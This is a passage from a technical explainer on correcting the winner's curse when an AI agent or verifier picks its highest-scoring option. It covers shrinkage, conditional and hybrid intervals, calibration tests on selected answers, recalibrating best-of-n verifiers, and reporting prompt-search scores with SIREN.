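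**Conditional inference** treats the winner's score as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's score, since the winner had to exceed it. It then finds the true values that would make the observed score unsurprising. With the typical top two scores of 2.50 and 1.82, the estimate is 1.84. The 95% interval runs from −3.1 to 4.4, nearly twice as wide as the uncorrected interval of 0.5 to 4.5. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) calls such intervals too wide to be practically useful and proposes adding a controlled amount of randomness to the choice instead. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) objects that randomizing the choice makes it worse, though the 2026 method sets the amount of randomness to limit that loss.

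**Hybrid inference** limits the conditional interval to a range that would very probably cover the true values of all the options at once. In the example, the lower end can't fall below −1.1. The method still needs normal errors with a known or estimable covariance, and it slightly widens the interval even when the winner is far ahead. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) reports that hybrid intervals performed extremely well in simulations, but that their guarantee holds only on average over all possible winners, not for each winner separately.

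### Seven ways to judge a correction

Berman and colleagues judged these methods on seven criteria. Three compare the estimate with the chosen option's true value: average error, mean squared error and how often the 95% interval contains that value. Three more make the same comparisons with the best option's true value, and the seventh is regret.

The main simulations had two treatments, 20 to 100 participants in total, and 20,000 repetitions per setting. The gap between the treatments ranged from 0 to 1 standard deviation of individual outcomes. The comparison also included empirical likelihood, which builds intervals by reweighting the observed data instead of assuming normal errors, and a version of shrinkage that estimates the prior from the scores. No method did best in every setting.

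| Gap between treatments | Smallest average error | Smallest mean squared error | Best interval coverage | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage or bootstrap | Sample splitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting or bootstrap | Shrinkage or no correction | Empirical likelihood or hybrid | No correction |
| 0.8 or more | No correction | No correction | No correction | No correction |

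Sample splitting is cross-fitting without the swap.

Another simulation used settings matched to results from Optimizely, a company that runs website experiments. It compared 2 to 10 versions of a page, with 5,700 visitors and a success rate of about 63%, and 82% of the versions had no effect. Cross-fitting had the smallest average error when there were few versions, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew. The uncorrected ranking had the least regret at every number of versions.

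The ranking that produces the worst forecast when treatments are equal can also produce the best choices. Shrinkage and fixed margins don't reorder equally noisy scores, and the bootstrap adjusts the forecast only after the choice, so none of them can reduce regret. Choosing with only part of the data increases regret. With 20 participants per treatment and a gap of 0.5, average regret is 0.028 standard deviations when choosing with all the data and 0.066 when choosing with half.

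The advantage of the raw ranking depends on how these simulations were designed. They divided participants evenly, which made the scores about equally noisy, and they measured regret only among the options being ranked.

### What each remedy needs to know

To apply shrinkage, an agent needs to know the average and spread of true values as well as the noise in each score. Mudd and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong average by shrinking estimates towards zero in simulations where the true average was above zero. As the true average rose, ordinary shrinkage did worse and the raw estimates did better, because shrinkage was removing real gains.

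Hu and Tang encountered two such failures. Their Bayes gate did worst on GSM8K, ending 5.7 points behind the plain rule, and its prior for that task came from a single pilot run. Another version estimated the prior during the run. When its estimate of the spread collapsed, it began accepting rewrites that scored lower than the incumbent in measurement, so they required the measured gain to be positive.

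An agent can set a fixed margin using only a record of similar choices. In the variation where every score is 1 too high, an agent that had learned from past results to use a margin of 2.0 would get the full 1.30. But the right margin changes with the default. If the default rises to 1.5 and the margin stays at 1.0, the agent gets 1.53 instead of 1.56.

The 95% rule is the most sensitive to an error in the noise estimate, because it depends on the whole posterior distribution, including its width. Suppose the agent believes the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is 1. The cutoff falls from 4.33 to 2.17, and the agent acts in 64% of decisions instead of 2%. Of those actions, 27% turn out worse than the default, although the agent believed the chance of this was at most 5% for each one.

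Cross-fitting and the bootstrap need no prior, but neither can detect an error that is present in all the data.

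## How to test whether an agent discounts its top estimates enough

An agent discounts its top estimates enough if the options it chooses turn out, on average, to be worth what it forecast. This has to hold at every level of forecast and for every number of options:

average outcome, given that the agent chose an option with forecast f from N options = f

Both conditions are needed because an agent that overstates the value of its choice among 256 options and understates it among 4 could have an average error of zero. The requirement also rules out discounting too much.

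### Why calibration over all options is not enough

Developers more often check calibration over all the options an agent scored, whether or not it chose them. The loosest version of this check requires only that the errors average zero. The agent from the shrinkage section that multiplies scores by 0.9 instead of 0.5 passes, because its errors above and below the mean cancel.

A stricter check groups options by forecast and compares each group's average outcome with its forecast. It would catch that agent, but it can still miss a problem among the chosen options. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) gives a small example. A model predicts a 10% chance of success for each of 1,000 items, and 100 of them succeed. A later step selects 200 of the items, of which 40 succeed, so the success rate among selected items is 20%. If the error is the outcome minus the forecast, then at any given forecast

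average error among selected items = covariance of error and selection / share selected

Here the covariance is (40 − 0.1 × 200)/1,000 = 0.02. Dividing by 0.2 gives an error of 0.10.

In this case the selection step used evidence about success that the forecast did not include. If selection depends only on the forecast and chance, calibrated forecasts stay calibrated after selection, as *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (2012) explains for advertisements ranked by predicted clicks. They also stay calibrated in the running example, where the options and their errors are independent.

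The case is different for answers to the same question, because their scores show how hard the question is. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and a verifier scores some answers 0.85 and the rest low.

- On easy questions, 80% of answers score 0.85, and 95% of those are right.
- On hard questions, 20% of answers score 0.85, and 45% of those are right.

Across all answers, a score of 0.85 is exactly calibrated because four fifths of the answers with that score come from easy questions. But if the agent writes 16 answers to each question and returns one with the highest score, nearly every question, easy or hard, yields an answer scoring 0.85, so only 70% of the returned answers with that score are right. With 4 answers per question, 76% are right.

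An agent can avoid this by making a single forecast, with a probability for each possible state of the world, and deriving the value of every action from it. According to the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the estimate for the chosen action is then reliable if the probabilities are calibrated. The choice depends only on the forecast, so knowing which action was chosen adds no information beyond the forecast itself. But this calibration is much harder to check than that of one score at a time, because each distinct set of probabilities has to match the actual frequencies.

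Selection can also improve calibration. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes a model that is calibrated on one type of input and wrong on another. If the model answers only the first type, the answers it gives are calibrated, even though its predictions across all inputs are not. Because selection can make calibration better or worse, the check has to use the options the agent actually chose.

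### Running the test

1. Before the agent acts, record its forecast, the number of options, all their scores and the value of the default. The agent should face its usual payoffs, because in Zhou and colleagues' experiment agents stated higher confidence when they gained from being selected.
2. Measure the outcome on data that played no part in the choice. The measurement can be noisy as long as it is right on average.
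3. Subtract the outcome from the forecast and average this gap over many decisions. It should be zero.
4. Regress outcomes on forecasts. The slope should be 1 and the intercept 0.
5. Plot the average gap against the number of options. It should be zero throughout.

The next table shows the average gap for four agents in the running example, where true values and noise both have a standard deviation of 1. The results for one option also apply to an option picked at random.

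| Options | Correct shrinkage (0.5) | Prior too wide (0.9) | Fixed subtraction of 1.25 | Correct shrinkage, but all scores 1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.52 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If an agent's prior is too wide, its discounted estimates show little average error when it has only one option, but the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its actual value grows as the agent compares more options. A gap that stays the same size regardless of the number of options suggests an error that all the options share.

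The agent that subtracts 1.25 has no average gap between forecast and actual value at 16 options, but its error depends on its top score. When its top score is 3.5, it forecasts 2.25 for an option worth 1.75. When its top score is 1.5, it forecasts 0.25 for an option worth 0.75. The slope of actual value against forecast is therefore 0.5 instead of 1. For the agent with too wide a prior, the slope is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56.

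The regression has to predict outcomes from forecasts. The reverse regression gives a slope below 1 even for an agent that discounts correctly, because good forecasts vary less than outcomes. For options picked at random in the running example, forecasts have half the variance of true values, so regressing forecasts on true values gives a slope of 0.5.

If an agent usually compares the same number of options, a developer can vary that number by giving it random subsets, such as 4 of the 16 options in some decisions.

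### How many decisions the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of decisions must be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the gap)² / (size of the gap)²

In the running example, the true value of a chosen option varies around a correct forecast with a standard deviation of 0.71. Detecting an average gap of 0.25 therefore takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0625, or about 63 decisions. Detecting a gap of 0.1 would take about 390. The agent with too wide a prior has a gap of 1.0 at 16 options, so a few decisions would often be enough to detect it.

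These numbers apply when the outcome reveals the true value exactly. If measuring the outcome adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, detecting a gap of 0.25 takes about 190 decisions.

Testing the slope takes far more data than testing the average gap. An agent that multiplies scores by 0.6 instead of 0.5 has an average gap of 0.25 at 16 options and a slope of 0.83. Detecting its error would take 63 decisions using the average gap but more than 600 using the slope, because the top scores from batches of the same size don't vary much. It makes sense to test the average gap first and use the slope when there are hundreds of decisions.

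The formula also requires independent decisions. If 63 changes are judged on the same set of items, or against the same incumbent that scored high by luck, they share part of their error and so provide less information than 63 separate choices. A result near zero doesn't prove good calibration, because with 63 decisions the 95% interval for the average gap extends about 0.17 on either side. A developer should report that interval with the result.

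### A verifier before and after selection

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (*StartLux-Decision*, 2026) ran this kind of test on language models that judge other models' answers. They built a family of "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a tool call is valid. In the best-of-n experiments, a decision model served as the verifier, estimating the probability that each candidate answer was right.

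When a 9-billion-parameter verifier gave individual answers 80% to 90% confidence, 92% of them were right. Among answers chosen as the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, 78% of those in the same confidence range were right. The same verifier was therefore slightly underconfident about individual answers but overconfident about the chosen ones.

The wider comparison used nine verifiers, including two decision models from other developers and four chat models. The tasks were arithmetic problems from several data sets and reasoning problems. Zhuang and colleagues first calibrated each verifier conventionally, on individual answers. With 16 candidates, the selected answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 generator-verifier pairings. The overconfidence grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. Many pairings share a model or a data set, so they are not 113 independent tests.

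The paper attributes the gap partly to lucky scores and partly to question difficulty. It proves that accuracy at a given winning score can't rise with N if easier questions produce higher scores and an answer with a given score is more likely to be right on an easier question. If the best of 32 answers scores only 0.85, the question is probably hard, because an easy one would have produced a higher score.

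Zhuang and colleagues used the average score of the competing answers as a rough measure of how easy each question was. Among answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy was 75.6% on roughly the hardest third of questions, 93.4% on the middle group and 98.3% on the easiest. They say this pattern is consistent with the second condition but doesn't establish it.

Selection also invalidated the thresholds for accepting an answer. On half of the problems, Zhuang and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold above which they could be 95% sure that at most 5% of answers were wrong. They then measured the error rate on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairings when they set the thresholds on individual answers and applied them to the best of 16, but in none when they set the thresholds on selected answers. The next table gives error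 rates for their own verifiers on arithmetic data sets that the models had not seen in training.

| Candidates | Verifier | Threshold set on individual answers | Threshold set on selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 billion parameters | 10.1% | 3.5–4.3% for all three |
| 32 | 9 billion | 9.3% | |
| 32 | 27 billion | 7.6% | |
| 256 | 4 billion | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| 256 | 9 billion | 11.6% | 3.3% |
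| 256 | 27 billion | 7.8% | 3.7% |

These are averages over the 20 splits, and even the thresholds set on selected answers exceeded the target in up to four splits.

Choosing which questions to reason about is also a form of selection. Some of these models answer immediately when they are confident and reason at length when they aren't. For 11 of 12 models, answers given after reasoning were less accurate than other answers with the same stated confidence, because the questions that needed reasoning were harder. The effect can reverse on tasks where reasoning helps a lot.

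### Recalibrating on the selected answers

Zhuang and colleagues corrected the confidence levels using only answers that had already gone through selection. They ran the full selection rule on questions with known answers and kept the answers it returned. They then used logistic regression to predict whether each answer was right from its stated confidence, the average score of all the candidates, N and log N. Finally, they fitted a curve that converts each prediction into a confidence level, constrained so that a higher prediction never gives a lower confidence.

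The average score gives information about difficulty that the winner's own score lacks. For models that reason only when unsure, the correction similarly used their confidence from before they reasoned. The next table shows stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| System | Calibrated on individual answers | Calibrated on returned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 to 32 answers | +0.8 to +14.6 | −1.2 to +0.3 |
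| Reasoning only when unsure | up to +16 | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Unsure questions go to a larger model | +2.3 to +8.4 | −0.6 to +0.5 |
| Selection followed by reasoning | +2.1 to +7.3 | −1.4 to +0.7 |
| Another team's system | −10.7 to +18.1 | −7.4 to +4.4 |

Across 184 settings of the first four kinds, the largest remaining gap was 2.7 points. But up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained when Zhuang and colleagues applied a correction to data sets other than those used to fit it. They advise recalibrating whenever the number of candidates, the model that writes the answers or the type of task changes.

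The correction doesn't change which answer ranks first, but it can change whether the agent accepts that answer or asks for help. The accepted answers then come from a different mix of questions, so a developer has to run the test again after recalibrating. The 2012 work on advertisements describes the same loop, in which correcting the predictions changes which advertisements appear and so which data the predictions have to match.

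### Catching an agent that discounts too much

An agent can pass the gap test without being useful. For example, an agent that picks at random and always forecasts the overall average has an average gap of zero, and an agent that always keeps the default makes no forecasts that could be wrong. The 95% rule from the previous section also has a gap of zero, but it earned only 1.02 per decision, compared with 1.30 for the posterior mean.

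A two-sided test also fails an agent that underestimates the value of its choices. In the running example, an agent that shrinks its scores twice has an average gap of about −0.6 with 16 options and a slope of 2. A test that checked only for overestimation would pass this agent.

**Options known to be equal** show how much of the gap comes from noise alone. A developer can enter 16 copies of the same prompt, which all have the same true value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the top score will be 1.77 too high on average. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* simulated this with equally good prompts scored on 500 items. The highest score overstated true accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with 3 prompts and by 4.0 with 50. When one system tried 50 prompts and an equally good system tried 3, the first had the higher top score 94% of the time.

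An agent that fails the test on equal options may still discount correctly on ordinary batches. If it correctly halves its scores for ordinary batches, it will forecast 0.88 for the best of 16 identical options, all worth zero, because such a batch is unlike those it normally meets. An agent that estimates the spread of true values from each batch should come much closer to zero.

**Occasional random choices** let the developer measure the value of options the agent would normally reject. In the running example, the top-scoring of 16 options is worth 1.25 on average and the second 0.91, so taking the second in one decision out of 20 lowers the average value per decision by only 0.017. If the developer records the probability of each random choice, they can also estimate the value of other decision rules by inverse probability weighting, as in the refugee study.

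A developer can also use random choices to check whether an agent abstains too often. With a default worth 1.0, the top options that the 95% rule rejects are worth 1.23 on average. A developer who occasionally took them anyway would need about 100 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This test is suitable for trying a prompt on a few users but not for actions that could do lasting harm.

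**Regret** directly measures how much value poor choices lose, but estimating it can reintroduce the optimizer's curse. Suppose the developer measures all 16 options once more, with noise of 1, and subtracts the new score of the agent's choice from the highest new score. The highest new score is too high on average, so the apparent regret averages 1.25, while the true figure is 0.52.

A safer method is to pick a rival using the old and new scores together, then measure both the rival and the agent's choice again. This gives an average regret of 0.19, which is too low because the rival is often not the best option. The true regret lies between the two methods' results, 0.19 and 1.25, and more measurements narrow the range. It is usually easier to compare the agent's average outcome with that of simple rules, such as always keeping the default or always taking the highest score.

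### Intervals for a winner

If an agent states a 95% interval as well as a single forecast, the interval should contain the chosen option's true value 95% of the time. The usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of noise, doesn't do this for an option chosen because it scored highest, as *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) points out. In the running example with 16 options, it contains the chosen option's true value about 81% of the time. If the 16 options were equally good, the figure would be 67%.

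In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) developed the conditional and hybrid intervals described in the previous section. Because the hybrid is usually much narrower, they recommend it unless someone needs a guarantee for each possible winner.

Their estimates of economic mobility show the difference. They picked the neighbourhoods with the highest estimates in 50 American urban areas and calculated the percentile-point gain in adult income for children from poorer families.

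| Method | Average estimated gain | Average width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

In simulations of this setting, Andrews and colleagues also tested Bayesian intervals based on a normal prior. The intervals' coverage ranged from 1% in some areas to over 80% in others, partly because the true effects weren't normally distributed. An agent that shrinks its estimates may therefore still need this check on its intervals.

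The methods can also help explain a single disappointing result. In the 1980s, the JOBSTART trial tested job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites. At the most successful site, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The US Department of Labor then tried to copy the programme at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135, with a standard error of $1,315.

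Andrews and colleagues concluded that the winner's curse alone couldn't explain the failure. They calculated the range in which a follow-up result should fall if the programme worked equally well at the new sites, allowing for noise in both studies, and the range contained only gains. In simulations based on the trial, the highest estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000. But in the actual data, San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. San Jose had unusually close ties with local employers, which the new sites may not have been able to copy.

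The original standard errors no longer exist, so they had to be reconstructed. The conclusion would change only if the true standard errors were at least 1.72 times as large as the reconstructed ones.

A Bayesian estimate for San Jose would probably have been lower. In the same simulations, the variance of the true effects was only a little over a quarter of the variance of the estimates, so with a normal prior, an estimate so far above the rest would shrink by much more than $3. The hybrid interval assumes nothing about how true effects vary, so under that method a large lead is good evidence of a large effect. When a test finds a gap, a developer should therefore check whether conditions changed between choice and outcome before increasing the discount.

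Newer methods extend these intervals. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* also gives useful intervals for options that nearly won, and *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* lists top-ranked leaderboard models as one application.

### Scores reported after a prompt search

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* introduces SIREN, a method for reporting performance after a program has searched for good prompts. It works as follows.

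1. The search finishes, and the developer fixes a shortlist of prompts.
2. The developer scores every prompt on the shortlist on items that the search did not use.
3. SIREN splits those items at random into two halves. It uses one half to give each prompt a weight, with more weight for higher scores, and the other half to calculate the weighted average score.
4. It repeats this for ten splits and averages the results.
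5. To get an interval, it randomly reweights the items many times. Each item keeps the same random weight wherever it appears, which accounts for its effect on both the choice of weights and the final score.

In simulations with 50 equally good prompts, the ordinary 95% interval around the highest score contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high. SIREN's intervals contained it about 94% of the time. With two prompts close but not equal in quality, coverage fell to 89.8% when each split picked a single winner instead of using SIREN's smooth weights, because small changes in the data could switch the winner.

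The tests on real data used mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 11 language models. The highest score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above a common reference, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. Much of that difference comes from the reference itself, which is the expected accuracy when prompts are chosen at random according to SIREN's own weights. Under the settings used, a prompt that scored 35% got only about 5% more weight than one that scored 30%, so SIREN was estimating something close to the shortlist's average accuracy, whereas most developers would deploy the best prompt.

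The paper addresses this by comparing each method with its own target. The highest score was then off by 0.22 points and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. But this check treats the scores on all the available items as the truth, so it can't show how far luck on those items raised the highest score. A smaller test kept some items out of both the search and the reporting. SIREN estimated 32.69%, and its rule scored 32.03% on those items.

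SIREN's proof covers a fixed shortlist and a smooth weighting rule, but not an open-ended search. A developer who will deploy one prompt can test it more directly by scoring it on fresh items. The sample still has to be large enough. Hu and Tang's audit on 64 unused items removed the average error, but single estimates were typically off by about 6 points.

### Reused data, late outcomes and rare disasters

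A test set loses its value if developers use it to tune the discount. If they try 20 shrinkage factors and keep the one with the smallest measured gap, they are again picking the best-looking of several noisy measurements. The final check needs decisions that weren't used for tuning.

Late outcomes can also make the results available at any time a biased sample, because projects that fail quickly may report sooner than those that succeed slowly, or the reverse. Recording every forecast with the date its outcome is due shows which results are missing. Early measurements can help, but a measure such as next-day retention doesn't show whether users stay for a year.

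The test can miss rare disasters. If one chosen option in 1,000 causes a loss of 250 that the agent's forecasts ignore, the average gap is 0.25, but 63 decisions have a 94% chance of containing no disaster. The losses also make the outcomes far more variable, so detecting the gap takes about 7,900 decisions instead of 63. Even if none of the 63 decisions ends in disaster, the result is compatible with a disaster rate of nearly 5%. An agent whose actions could do that much damage needs a separate limit on the probability of harm.
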